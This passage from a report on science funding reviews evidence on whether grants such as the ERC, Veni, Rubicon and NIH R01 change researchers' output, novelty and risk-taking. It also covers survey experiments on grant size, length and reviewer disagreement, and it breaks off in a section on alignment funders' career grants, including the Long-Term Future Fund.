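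Among R01 applicants, near misses received $0.29 million less from NIH than narrow winners in the first five years, a small gap given that an R01 was worth about $1.3 million. Many near misses had presumably applied to NIH again and won. The gap disappeared over the next five years. Wang, Jones and Wang found no sign that near misses received more from other funders than winners did.

NWO, the Dutch research council that runs the Rubicon scheme, had judged all the applicants in the study good enough to fund and rejected some only for lack of money. Non and colleagues think many of those rejected found another academic post, although they had no employment records to confirm it. A rejected applicant who got a longer post might even have been better off than a winner, who had to look for new work within two years.

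### Why the findings are compatible

Winning a Dutch Veni grant made later grants and professorships more likely, while narrowly missing a US R01 grant was followed by more influential papers. These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A grant can help its holder win the next competition by impressing reviewers, without improving the research, and this appears to have happened in the Dutch data.

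The findings about later funding also seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Veni winners received much more money than non-winners, whereas ERC winners near the cut-off did not have more grants in total. Bol and colleagues added up euros from four large competitions, excluding university money and smaller grants, while Ghirelli and colleagues counted grants of any size from any source. A scientist with several small grants instead of one large one would score much lower on the first measure but higher on the second.

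The studies also differ in how they count people who give up. In the Rubicon results, someone who stops publishing counts both as having stopped and as having few papers, but contributes no later papers to the citation averages. The main R01 comparison leaves out people who disappear completely from the NIH system. The Veni average includes applicants who never seek another grant, with their later funding recorded as zero. The same decision to quit can therefore lower the average for unsuccessful applicants in one study and raise it in another.

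Applicants' circumstances also matter. A junior scientist who misses an R01 may have an established laboratory to keep running, while a Rubicon applicant has just finished a PhD and is looking for a first job. The grants differ greatly in size too, so two years abroad could have little effect on a career even if five years of research money had a large one.

### Larger gains among the top-ranked

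Difference-in-differences estimates are more favourable to the ERC grants. Ghirelli and colleagues compared all winners with the better-ranked half of the non-winners and followed both groups from five years before the decision to nine years after. By the ninth year, Starting Grant winners had a higher h-index and more papers in the top 1% of journals than expected from the change among non-winners. Advanced Grant winners had more papers overall and more in the top 10% of journals. Any benefits usually took at least seven years to appear, which is longer than the grant lasts.

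Among Starting Grant winners, the gains were clearest in chemistry, where winners published more papers, including more in leading journals, and had a higher h-index. But the sample included only 117 unsuccessful chemistry applicants, and only about half of them were in this comparison. Across the two types of grant, output also rose in medicine, earth and space science, and some social sciences. The team points out that these fields need expensive laboratories or fieldwork, so a large grant might make more difference there.

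The team then divided the winners by rank. For both types of grant, those in the lower half had no significant gain in output or citations, which agrees with the results at the cut-off. Those in the upper half published more papers, including more in leading journals, and had a higher h-index. As in the example with ten applicants, the grants may have helped the best-ranked people a lot and those near the cut-off very little.

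The grants may not have caused all of these gains. Winners and non-winners had been progressing at similar rates before the decision, which suggests that the winners weren't already pulling ahead, but the two groups might still have diverged afterwards without the grants. ERC panels may have recognised people on the verge of their best work, who would probably have been ranked at the top, where the gains appeared.

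Winners also received more EU money later, so the gains may come partly from other grants. Dropping the rejected applicants who later won an ERC grant probably removed some of the strongest people from the comparison group, which would make the ERC look more effective than it was. This makes the gains among top-ranked winners less convincing, but the lack of an effect at the cut-off more convincing.

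### What a null result at the cut-off means for a whole scheme

Comparisons at the cut-off most directly show the likely effect of a small change in a scheme's budget. If the lowest-ranked winners do no better than the applicants just below them, awarding slightly more or fewer grants will probably make little difference to the output of scientists near the cut-off. A null result there is not direct evidence about applicants at the top of the ranking.

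A comparison at the cut-off doesn't show that a funder could abolish the scheme without harming science. One rejected applicant can often find money elsewhere because most of the strongest competitors already have grants. If the European Research Council (ERC) closed, thousands of its winners would compete for the same national and university grants, and many would fail. Even now, an unsuccessful ERC applicant who wins a national grant may take it from someone else. A cut-off study wouldn't count that person's lost research, so it can understate what the ERC adds to science.

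Breakthroughs are rare, which also makes a grant's effect on them hard to detect. Suppose a grant doubled a scientist's chance of making one from 2% to 4%. For several measures, Ghirelli and colleagues examined applicants within five places of the cut-off, including 678 winners and 506 non-winners who had applied for Starting Grants. A simple comparison of groups that size would detect the doubling only slightly more than half the time. Regression discontinuity would detect it less often, because it must also estimate the trend on each side of the cut-off. A high-risk scheme could therefore achieve its main purpose without showing a detectable effect in a study like this.

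None of the four studies measures how risky the research was. Ghirelli and colleagues found no credible publication measure in their data of whether ERC grants encourage high-risk, high-gain research, so they left the question unexplored. The main published test of the grants at the cut-off therefore did not test the aim for which the EU founded the ERC. In *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz have since examined the novelty of winners' papers, which is different from risk, and found no increase.

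The R01 study compared the spread of citations as well as their average, which gives a small clue about risk-taking. Riskier projects should produce a wider spread, but it was about the same for narrow winners and near misses. However, R01 applicants aren't asked to propose risky work, so this result can't show what a New Innovator Award or a Starting Grant would do.

IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023), a summary from the German research institute that published the ERC study, suggests that costly peer review may not be the best way to choose among applicants near the cut-off. One alternative is a partial lottery, in which reviewers accept the clear winners, reject the clear failures and draw lots among the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have all tried some form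 of this.

The null result alone does not justify a lottery. A panel might rank people accurately even if the grant made no difference to them, and Non and colleagues found that better-ranked Rubicon applicants tended to have slightly better records later. But a lottery would produce better evidence. Chance would decide the outcome for everyone in the middle group, so researchers could compare all of them directly instead of relying on the few next to the cut-off.

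## What publication records show about novelty and selection

The studies of applicants near the funding cut-off had no good measure of risk, so they could not show whether high-risk schemes fund high-risk research. Other researchers have tried to address this by measuring how novel applicants' published work is. They examine whether funders choose scientists with a record of novelty, and whether winning a grant makes scientists' later work more novel.

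### Computing novelty from cited journals

The main European studies use or adapt a measure from Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, in *Bias against novelty in science*. It treats the journals that a paper cites as a rough guide to the knowledge it combines. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every pair of journals that the paper cites.
2. Keep only the pairs that no earlier paper has cited together.
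3. Score each new pair by how different the two journals are.
4. Add up the scores.

Suppose a paper on how bats navigate cites a bat journal, a robotics journal and an acoustics journal. Earlier papers have cited the acoustics journal with each of the other two, but none has cited the bat and robotics journals together, so only that pair is new. We measure how different those two journals are by counting how often papers from the previous three years cited each one alongside other journals. The table includes a bird journal for comparison.

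| | Cited with acoustics | Cited with zoology | Cited with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat journal | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Robotics journal | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Bird journal | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries, add the results, and divide by the product of the two rows' lengths. (A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for all three rows.) For the bat and robotics journals this gives (3×4 + 4×0 + 0×3) ÷ (5×5) = 0.48, so the novelty score is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the paper had instead made the first link between the bat and bird journals, the similarity would be 0.96 and the score 0.04.

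In the main study of the ERC, a paper counts as highly novel if its score is in the top 1% for its field and year. A scientist counts as highly novel if they published at least one such paper in the previous five years.

One highly novel paper is weak evidence of a lasting taste for unusual research. ERC applicants published an average of 18 papers each over five years. If every paper had an independent 1% chance of being highly novel, someone with 18 papers would have about a 17% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁸). In fact, 14% of applicants had one, so luck could explain much of who qualifies.

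The argument for using novelty as a proxy for risk is that citation counts vary more among novel papers than among others. Wang and colleagues found this when they tested their measure of novelty on 1,056,936 articles published in 2001.

### The ERC's penalty for novel applicants

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, applied this measure to 10,036 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013, when the ERC's stated mission was high-risk, high-gain research. Their data included all the funded applications and a sample of the rejected ones, which they weighted to represent the full pool. They dropped applicants with no papers in the previous five years, leaving 8,717 applications. Their early-career group covers Starting Grants and the Consolidator Grants that the ERC split off in 2013, so it includes applicants up to 12 years past the doctorate.

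Among applicants with similar numbers of papers, in the same fields, countries and years, novelty was associated with a lower chance of winning a grant. The raw success rates showed no strong overall penalty for novelty because people who publish a lot are more likely both to have a highly novel paper and to win a grant.

The team reported the penalty as coefficients from a statistical model, which are hard to interpret, so the table converts them into chances of funding for an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance, close to the ERC's average at the time. The estimates adjust for whether the applicant had a paper among the most-cited 1% in its field.

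| Applicants | Chance without a highly novel paper | Chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 7.1% |
| Early-career | 10% | 6.8% |
| Established | 10% | 7.3% |

A highly novel record therefore reduced applicants' chance of winning by roughly three-tenths. The penalty was largest for early-career applicants, but only by about half a percentage point in this example. The gap between the two coefficients (0.041) is less than half its standard error (about 0.09), so it could easily be due to chance. It also appeared only in the physical sciences and engineering, and disappeared when the team measured novelty by rare journal pairs instead of entirely new ones. There is good evidence that panels penalised novelty, but only weak evidence that they penalised early-career applicants more for it.

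The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also found that the penalty was stronger for applicants outside top institutions. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career applicants at top institutions escaped it. They suggest that panels tolerate novelty from people they already have some reason to trust. If so, the penalty hurts early-career scientists outside top institutions most.

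A strong citation record made up for the penalty without removing it. The next table uses the same conversion for early-career applicants, again starting from a 10% chance:

| Papers in the previous five years | Approximate chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor top-cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 6% |
| Both highly novel and top-cited | 16% |
| Top-cited only | 21% |

Applicants with both novel and highly cited papers best fit the ERC's old description of high risk and high gain, yet they were less likely to be selected than those with only highly cited papers.

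The penalty was about as large at the second step of review as at the first, although the team had expected most of it to arise at the first, when panels have the least time for each proposal. Haste therefore explains at most part of the penalty. Concern about feasibility may explain another part. One panel member quoted in the working paper warned applicants not to be "fooled" by the ERC's slogan about high risk.

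The ERC's panels may have been right. The team could not see the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so scientists with novel records may have sent in weaker proposals. The study had links to the ERC itself. Reinhilde Veugelers, a member of the team, sat on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018, and the ERC supplied the data. The ERC had changed its mission statement by September 2021, almost a year before the working paper appeared, so the change was not a response to the study. The published version replaced "risky" in the title with "novel", which describes more accurately what the team measured.

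### What happened after the award

Veugelers and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether the grants changed recipients' research, comparing the five years before each application with the five years after it. They excluded 340 rejected applications whose applicants won an ERC grant within five years.

Winning a grant had no significant effect on established scientists' chance of publishing a highly novel paper. Early-career winners became more likely to publish one, relative to early-career applicants rejected at the second step. The paper's summary says the effect holds only in this comparison, but its results also show a significant, slightly smaller effect relative to all unsuccessful early-career applicants. Winning did not raise the chance of publishing a top-cited paper at either career stage.

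About 60% of the winners' relative gain came from the rejected applicants, who became less likely to publish highly novel work. On the scale of the statistical model, the winners rose by 0.11 and the rejected applicants fell by 0.17, for a relative gain of 0.28.

This matters because two very different outcomes can produce the same estimate. Suppose 100 scientists win grants and 100 narrowly lose, and that 14 in each group had a highly novel paper beforehand:

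| | Winners with a novel paper afterwards | Rejected with a novel paper afterwards | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant encourages winners | 20 | 14 | 6 points |
| The rejected retreat | 14 | 8 | 6 points |

In the first case, six more scientists do novel work than before, and in the second, six fewer do, although the grant appears equally effective in both.

If a grant's measured effect comes from rejected applicants turning to safer work, whether the scheme succeeded depends on why they did so. Difference-in-differences assumes that rejected applicants show what the winners would have done without a grant. If scientists without secure funding generally drift towards safer work, the grant protected its winners from that drift, which is a real benefit. But if the rejection itself taught applicants to play safe, their later work doesn't show what would have happened without the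 competition, which may have reduced novelty overall.

The study's preferred explanation, offered cautiously, is a "lesson learned": rejected applicants concluded that funders don't reward risk and prepared safer work for their next attempt. This is plausible for people who reached the second step, since they had come close and had good reason to try again. About 37% of unsuccessful Starting Grant applicants did reapply. But the study is based on publication records, which can't show what anyone concluded from a rejection.

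Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their behaviour. Because panels marked down applicants with highly novel papers, the rejected group started with more of these papers. If publishing such papers is partly luck, rejected applicants would tend to publish fewer of them in the next five years, and winners more. The estimates fit this explanation well. Before the decision, early-career winners were clearly less likely to have a highly novel paper than applicants rejected at the second step (a difference of −0.23 in the model). Afterwards, the two groups were nearly equal (+0.06).

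The effect also disappeared when the team counted papers in the top 5% for novelty instead of the top 1%, and when it used the measure based on rare journal pairs. The evidence that ERC grants made newcomers bolder is therefore weak.

Ciarli and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but studied later applicants, from 2014 to 2020. Their measures of novelty were two of unusual combinations of knowledge and one of "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then suddenly become highly cited. They found no significant gain in novelty from ERC funding. The sleeping-beauty measure is poorly suited to such recent applicants, whose papers have had little time to follow that pattern. The conference abstract doesn't give effect sizes or separate early-career winners from established ones, so it can't rule out a modest benefit for the early-career group.

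### Novel scientists in a Swiss competition

Funders can also end up with little novel research if scientists who do novel work don't apply. Papers by ERC applicants were about as novel as those by researchers worldwide, with 1.01% in the top 1% for novelty. In Switzerland, scientists who did novel work were more likely than others to apply.

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examines SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme that funds collaborative breakthrough research. The programme is aimed at established scientists, so the study shows how reviewers treat novelty but not how they treat newcomers. The paper compares people who applied between 2008 and 2012 with 15,121 other scientists at Swiss universities. About 17% of applicants had recently published novel work, compared with 5% of non-applicants. Most of this gap arose because applicants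 were more senior and published much more. After adjusting for such differences, having recently published novel work raised a scientist's chance of applying in a given year from about 2.2% to 2.5%.

In review, applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to win, after adjusting for the applicants' records and the type of project. (The article describes this as "31 per cent less chance", but the estimate is in percentage points.) This is a very large penalty, but novel scientists led only about 35 of the 255 applications, and about 10 of those succeeded. The estimate was weaker when the team used a stricter definition of novelty.

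Reviewers didn't seem to mind a few novel scientists on a team. Teams with up to a third did about as well as teams with none, while those with more than two-thirds did much worse. But novel scientists made up 22% of the average team with the highest grade and 24% of the average team with the lowest, compared with 11% to 13% in grades 3 to 5. Only 22 applications received the top grade, so the high share among them could be chance. We would also expect this pattern if novel teams wrote some of the worst proposals and some of the best.

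### Separating risk from novelty at NIH

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) object to using novelty as a measure of risk, since either can occur without the other. For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren contradicted decades of medical opinion when they proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but their idea was fairly easy to test.

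To study the two separately, Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 funding periods of R01s and a closely related grant between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed the grant after 45% of them. They could see only funded grants, so they asked whether scientists who had taken more risks in one period were less likely to get another. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers credited to each grant:

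- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers, after adjusting for their age.
- **Disruption:** whether later researchers cited a paper without also citing the work it built on.
- **Pivoting:** the share of keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
- **Standing out:** the share of keyword pairs missing from the summaries of other grants in the same field and year.

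They measured novelty separately, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in biomedical papers within the previous three years.

The table compares roughly the riskiest tenth of grants on each scale with those at the safe end. The first column of results adjusts for the investigator, institution and field. The second also adjusts for the number and quality of papers published during the grant.

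| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate, riskiest against safest | Same, also adjusting for papers | Correlation with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 points | 4.3 points | −0.07 |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points | −0.03 |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points | 0.32 |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points | 0.16 |

On all four measures, riskier grants were less likely to be renewed. It isn't obvious which column is the better guide. Reviewers could reasonably prefer productive scientists, which favours the column that adjusts for papers. But taking a risk may itself lead scientists to publish less, and the adjustment removes some of that effect from the estimate.

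Novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. It was also almost unrelated to the two measures based on how papers were later cited. Novelty is therefore a poor stand-in for risk.

The NIH result and the ERC's penalty for novelty may both be right, because the studies measured different kinds of novelty. The ERC study looked for rare papers that linked distant journals for the first time. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted recently coined keyword pairs, which can indicate a fashionable topic as easily as an unusual one. Reviewers may well favor new topics but still dislike unfamiliar combinations of fields. The NIH study also covers only scientists who had already won a grant.

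On most of the measures, the penalty for risk was heavier for scientists on their first R01 and for early-stage investigators. It was lighter for members of the US National Academy of Sciences, although some of these estimates are imprecise. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the pattern should be reversed, because reviewers know least about what newcomers might achieve and a funder therefore has more to learn from letting them try. The study's data exclude the New Innovator and Pioneer Awards, so the finding concerns ordinary NIH review, which New Innovators must face when their award ends.

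A penalty for risk could still be sensible if risky projects were worth less. Among renewed grants, however, patents generally cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that riskier grants had to clear a higher bar to be renewed. Comparing only the grants that barely qualified would be more informative than comparing all renewed grants. For extreme outcomes, the advantage also disappeared after adjusting for earlier papers.

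The study excludes grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. A rarely cited paper can come from careless work as well as from a bold attempt. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, although the researchers think most did. They describe their results as robust correlations, not proof that taking risks caused NIH to turn scientists down.

### Whether a novel past means a risky proposal

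The ERC and Swiss studies both assume that scientists who published novel work will propose it again. Franzoni and Veugelers cite some support for this, from research suggesting that PhD students pick up their supervisors' attitude to risk and keep it for ten years after training. But a scientist with several projects may send the safest one to a funder they believe is cautious. In the NIH data, only about 40% of the papers that scientists published during a grant acknowledged that grant, and the rest could have been much bolder or much safer.

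Journal combinations are also an imperfect measure of a paper's novelty. A scientist who tests a daring theory using familiar literature gets a score of zero, while one who cites a distant journal in passing may get a high score. Every co-author gets the same credit, even those who did not contribute to the unusual idea. The Swiss team tried to exclude trivial combinations by counting only those that at least 20 later papers reused. This makes the measure better at finding useful ideas but worse at detecting risk, because it leaves out novel ideas that few later papers took up.

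Other measures of novelty can give quite different results. At the ERC, the correlation between having a highly novel paper and having one with very rare journal pairs was only 0.20. Newer methods detect words and phrases that have never appeared before. Franzoni and Veugelers report that these methods identify papers that led to Nobel Prizes better than citation-based measures do.

The most direct approach is to measure the novelty of the proposals themselves. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. The reviewers didn't know who the applicants were, so the applicants' reputations can't explain the lower scores.

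Franzoni and Veugelers report that, over ten years of grant competitions at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score and budget. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals on average, so this reduced their chances by 7% to 9%. The ERC's penalty was much larger, at about 30%, although the two studies define novelty differently.

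If the problem arises when panels seek agreement, funders could let individual members overrule the group. One proposal is to give each member a "golden ticket" to fund one application per round, whatever the others think. In simulations, this helped novel applications. It could also help risky ones if they divide reviewers in the same way, but a member could just as easily use the ticket on a safe favourite.

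## What survey experiments show about willingness to take risks

Some researchers have run survey experiments, in which they describe an imaginary grant or proposal, vary its details at random, and compare the answers of people who saw different versions. They use this method because publication records can't show what the same scientist would have done with a different grant, or which bold projects never started.

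### What professors would do with a surprise grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors at about 150 US universities with large research budgets. They emailed 131,672 people in 2022 and 2023, and 3.3% completed the survey. The analysis covers 4,175 professors who did at least some research, in every field from medicine to the humanities. Of these, 59% had tenure. The rest were split roughly equally between those waiting for a tenure decision and those in posts that don't lead to one.

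So few people replied that the sample could be unusual, but respondents had publication and grant records much like other professors'. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the rewards and reminders, which moved the response rate between 1.9% and 4.5%. Using this variation, they found no sign that willingness to take part was related to people's answers.

Myers and Tham asked each professor to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant to spend on any research. They randomly set the grant's size at one of five values from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length at two to ten years. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

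The table converts the estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's length or size, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Change | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 (±2.0) | +1.8 (±1.0) |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 (±2.2) | +1.2 (±1.0) |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 (±2.0) | −1.7 (±1.0) |
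| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 (±2.0) | −1.1 (±1.0) |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 (±1.5) | −0.2 (±0.8) |

The clearest result is that professors with longer or larger grants cared less about speed. Larger grants also led more of them to expand current projects, and this finding is solid. Smaller grants favoured new directions, but that effect is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing ten effects at once (p = 0.12), and neither is the small increase in risk-taking with larger grants. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may need specialised staff who are hard to find, which would make a large sum easier to spend on current work.

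These effects are all small. By these estimates, making a grant 58% larger, as NIH recently did with the New Innovator Award, would raise the share of professors choosing riskier projects by 0.8 percentage points and lower the share choosing new directions by 0.7 points.

### How much money professors would give up for more time

In a second experiment, an imaginary donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. The first had a stated size and lasted two to five years. The second lasted six to ten years, and the professor named the size that would make it equally attractive. On average, the first grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors wanted $607,000 over 8 years for the second, giving up only 22% of the money for more than twice the time.

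Myers and Tham summarised these preferences with a formula in which a grant's value to a professor is proportional to size^0.77 × length^0.23. A grant that is 1% larger is then worth as much as one that is 3.3% longer. Adding a year to the average first grant is worth about $57,000, or 7% of its size.

Myers and Tham estimate that NIH's R35 gave researchers about 30% more time than traditional grants and 10–20% less money. With 30% more time and 15% less money, the R35 is about 6% less attractive than a traditional grant under the formula (0.85^0.77 × 1.3^0.23 ≈ 0.94). Younger professors were somewhat more willing to give up money for time, so a longer, smaller grant might attract more of them. Myers and Tham think a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how the winners do their research.

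### Job security and longer grants

Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking overall because tenured and untenured professors responded in opposite directions. Doubling the length raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 2.9 percentage points and lowered the share of untenured professors doing so by 3.6 points (±3.1), a difference of 6.5 points (±4.1).

Tenure made more difference than the design of the grant. With an average grant, an estimated 59% of tenured professors would pursue riskier projects, compared with 47% of those without tenure. No combination of grant size and length in the experiment raised the estimate for professors without tenure above 52%.

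Myers and Tham found the tenure difference by searching many characteristics for ones that changed the effect of a grant, which makes a chance finding more likely. Two search methods gave similar answers, but both used the same survey. Tenured professors also tend to be older and better known, so job security may explain only part of the difference.

If job security is the main reason, reserved awards have a serious problem. Professors on the tenure track were on average about two and a half years from their tenure review, and the contracts of those off the tenure track lasted about as long. A New Innovator whose review comes halfway through the five-year award needs something to show by then, even if the project needs four years to produce a result. A scientist who fails the review may no longer have a laboratory in which to use the remaining funding.

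Universities can't easily encourage risk-taking by forgiving failure. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that incentives to work hard conflict with incentives to take risks. A university can see a scientist's results much more easily than their effort. Rewarding results discourages bold projects, but rewarding everyone regardless of results gives scientists less reason to work hard.

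Evidence from real careers gives some support to the link with job security. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 US academics from five years before tenure to five years after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic after tenure, and nearly all kept at least one old one. Their papers became more novel, but a smaller share were among the most-cited 5%.

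The rise in novelty and the drop in highly cited papers are what one would expect if tenure freed researchers to take risks, but there are other explanations. Novelty rose gradually, without a sharp break at tenure, so some of the increase may come from age or experience. The drop in highly cited papers could mean that more risky projects failed, or that researchers felt less pressure to produce important work.

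### Whether a prestigious award protects the job

The experiment may understate the effect of a real award, because the imaginary grant came without a competition and so brought no prestige. As Myers and Tham point out, winning a competitive grant signals that other scientists value the holder's ideas. Unlike real grants, the imaginary one also brought the university no overhead money.

A New Innovator gains the award's prestige at the start and keeps it if the project fails. That prestige could therefore provide some insurance against failure, even if the length of the award doesn't. Dutch evidence on the Veni grant supports this, since researchers who narrowly won it later became full professors more often than those who narrowly missed it. But some New Innovators had trouble persuading their tenure committees to count the award.

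NIH could study how the New Innovator award affects tenure by following untenured applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed it. It would need to record who got tenure, when they were reviewed, and what their projects had produced by then. A higher tenure rate among the narrow winners would show that the award helps, but the most revealing cases would be winners whose projects had clearly failed before the review. Because NIH makes so few of these awards each year, it would have to combine many years of results.

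A funder could also test the effect of job security directly by choosing half of its winners at random and paying their universities to postpone the tenure review until after the grant ends. All the winners would have the same money and prestige, so if those with later reviews chose riskier projects, the timing of the review would be the likely reason.

### How scientists weigh disagreement among reviewers

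A scientist who is willing to take a risk must still get the proposal past a panel. Ranking by average score, as NIH does, hides disagreement among reviewers. A proposal that every reviewer scores 6 ranks the same as one that half score 9 and half score 3.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked experienced scientists which they would rather fund. They contacted 6,678 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants between 2012 and 2016. A total of 563, or 9.2% of those they could reach, completed one of two experiments. (Hutchins, Dumlao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, publicly reviewed this working paper for the Unjournal, which evaluates unpublished research.)

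In the main experiment, 313 scientists took the role of an NIH official and ranked proposals by priority in four sets of four. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the 30 reviewer scores for each proposal were invented. Participants saw all 30 scores, along with their average and spread. NIH's scale runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), but the figures here reverse it so that higher is better.

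A proposal's average reviewer score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the proposal's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. But among proposals with the same average, scientists preferred those that divided reviewers. Raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. Scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance.

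The table applies this exchange rate to three proposals from the experiment:

| Proposal | Average score | Variance | Average + 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 | 9.5 | 7.25 |
| B | 6.5 | 2.3 | 6.73 |
| C | 6.3 | 3.3 | 6.63 |

NIH's method ranks B first and ties A with C, while the scientists' preferences rank A first. Carson and colleagues applied both methods to four sets of scores, some from earlier experiments that imitated NIH review, and found that 4–6% of the funded projects would change. The figure was about 10% when they used the preferences of scientists whose own work was closest to the proposals.

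Participants closest to a proposal's subject valued disagreement most, while those furthest from it gave it almost no weight. This could be a problem for the New Innovator Award, in which generalists make the final assessment. However, participants who had worked on a wider range of topics were also more tolerant of disagreement, so a panel of generalists may behave differently from a panel of specialists in other subjects.

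In the second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four of ten proposals to fund and then learned that they could afford only three. The proposal they dropped tended to have divided reviewers more than the three they kept. When they could afford a fifth instead, they showed no preference for proposals that had divided reviewers. If real panels behave this way, a separate budget for bold research would help protect it when money is tight.

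### Whether panels should reward disagreement

A funder that asks a panel to reward boldness may achieve little if it then averages the scores as usual. It could give a small bonus to proposals that reviewers disagree about, or use disagreement only to break ties, which are common when few reviewers score each proposal.

A small bonus may not be enough to get risky proposals funded. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave mock reviews to 605 experienced reviewers and found that perceived risks affected their scores more than perceived strengths did. Scores also varied more when the descriptions were riskier. Risk may therefore lower a proposal's average score as well as increase disagreement about it. If it lowered the average by 0.5 points, the variance would have to rise by 5 to compensate, at the scientists' exchange rate between average score and variance.

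Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which rejected ideas deserve another chance. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected, and compared different ways of choosing some of them to rescue. The table shows how much higher the chosen papers ranked in later citations than papers picked by lottery, when each method rescued a number equal to 10% of those accepted:

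| Method of choosing | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last method, in which Wang used scores to imitate golden tickets, did no better than chance. But a reviewer with a real golden ticket might use knowledge that the scores don't capture. Average citation rank is also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, because a paper can't rise above the 100th percentile however important it becomes. Wang did not test the mixture of average score and disagreement that the biomedical scientists preferred.

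### Hypothetical and real choices

Survey respondents can say they would take a risk or fund a controversial proposal without facing any consequences. They may also interpret "riskier projects" differently, since Myers and Tham did not define the phrase. One professor may have been thinking of an experiment with a 5% chance of working, and another of a slightly ambitious paper.

People can be more cautious when their choices have consequences. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2022) asked master's students to choose among imaginary research projects and paid them in a way that disproportionately rewarded riskier choices. Most students still chose safer projects, even though this made a large payoff less likely. The students weren't experienced scientists, but the result is a reason to doubt that people who praise risky research will choose it themselves.

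NIH's actual decisions show a similar pattern. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that it renewed riskier grants less often. This doesn't necessarily contradict the scientists' stated preference for disagreement among reviewers. The participants in *Choose Your Moments* were interpreting other people's scores, whereas NIH reviewers must give their own. Someone might see a divided panel as a sign of an interesting idea but still give that idea a low score when reviewing it.

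Professors may exaggerate their willingness to take risks, so the finding that 53% would pursue riskier projects could easily be too high. But if they exaggerate equally for long and short grants, the comparison between the two is still sound.

Surveys can also separate features that real grants combine. At the universities in the survey, a grant that lasted one year longer was also about $500,000 larger on average, so it is hard to tell whether time or money changed a scientist's work. Myers and Tham could vary time and money independently because they didn't have to pay for the grants, which would have cost about $3.2 billion. A funder could run a much smaller trial with real money by giving all its winners the same amount and choosing at random whether each has five or seven years to spend it.

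## How alignment funders' fellowships and career grants work

A New Innovator Award pays a university so that one of its scientists can run a laboratory for five years. Alignment funders usually pay newcomers for a few weeks to a year, often directly, and many don't require a university post or even a degree. Their career grants cover living costs while someone learns, changes field or works independently. Their fellowships also provide a mentor and usually a place to work.

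### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund was an early source of career grants in AI safety. It started in 2017, when few other funders worked in the field, and closed in August 2026, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds runs several grant-making funds for donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. It reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average.

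The fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, the period with the most detailed figures (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The average grant was about $37,000, so a single New Innovator Award would have covered 64 of them.

Many of these grants bought one person's time. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe some from the following year:

- $40,000 for a six-month stipend to build language-model tools for alignment researchers
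- $82,298 for a year of research on technical approaches to alignment
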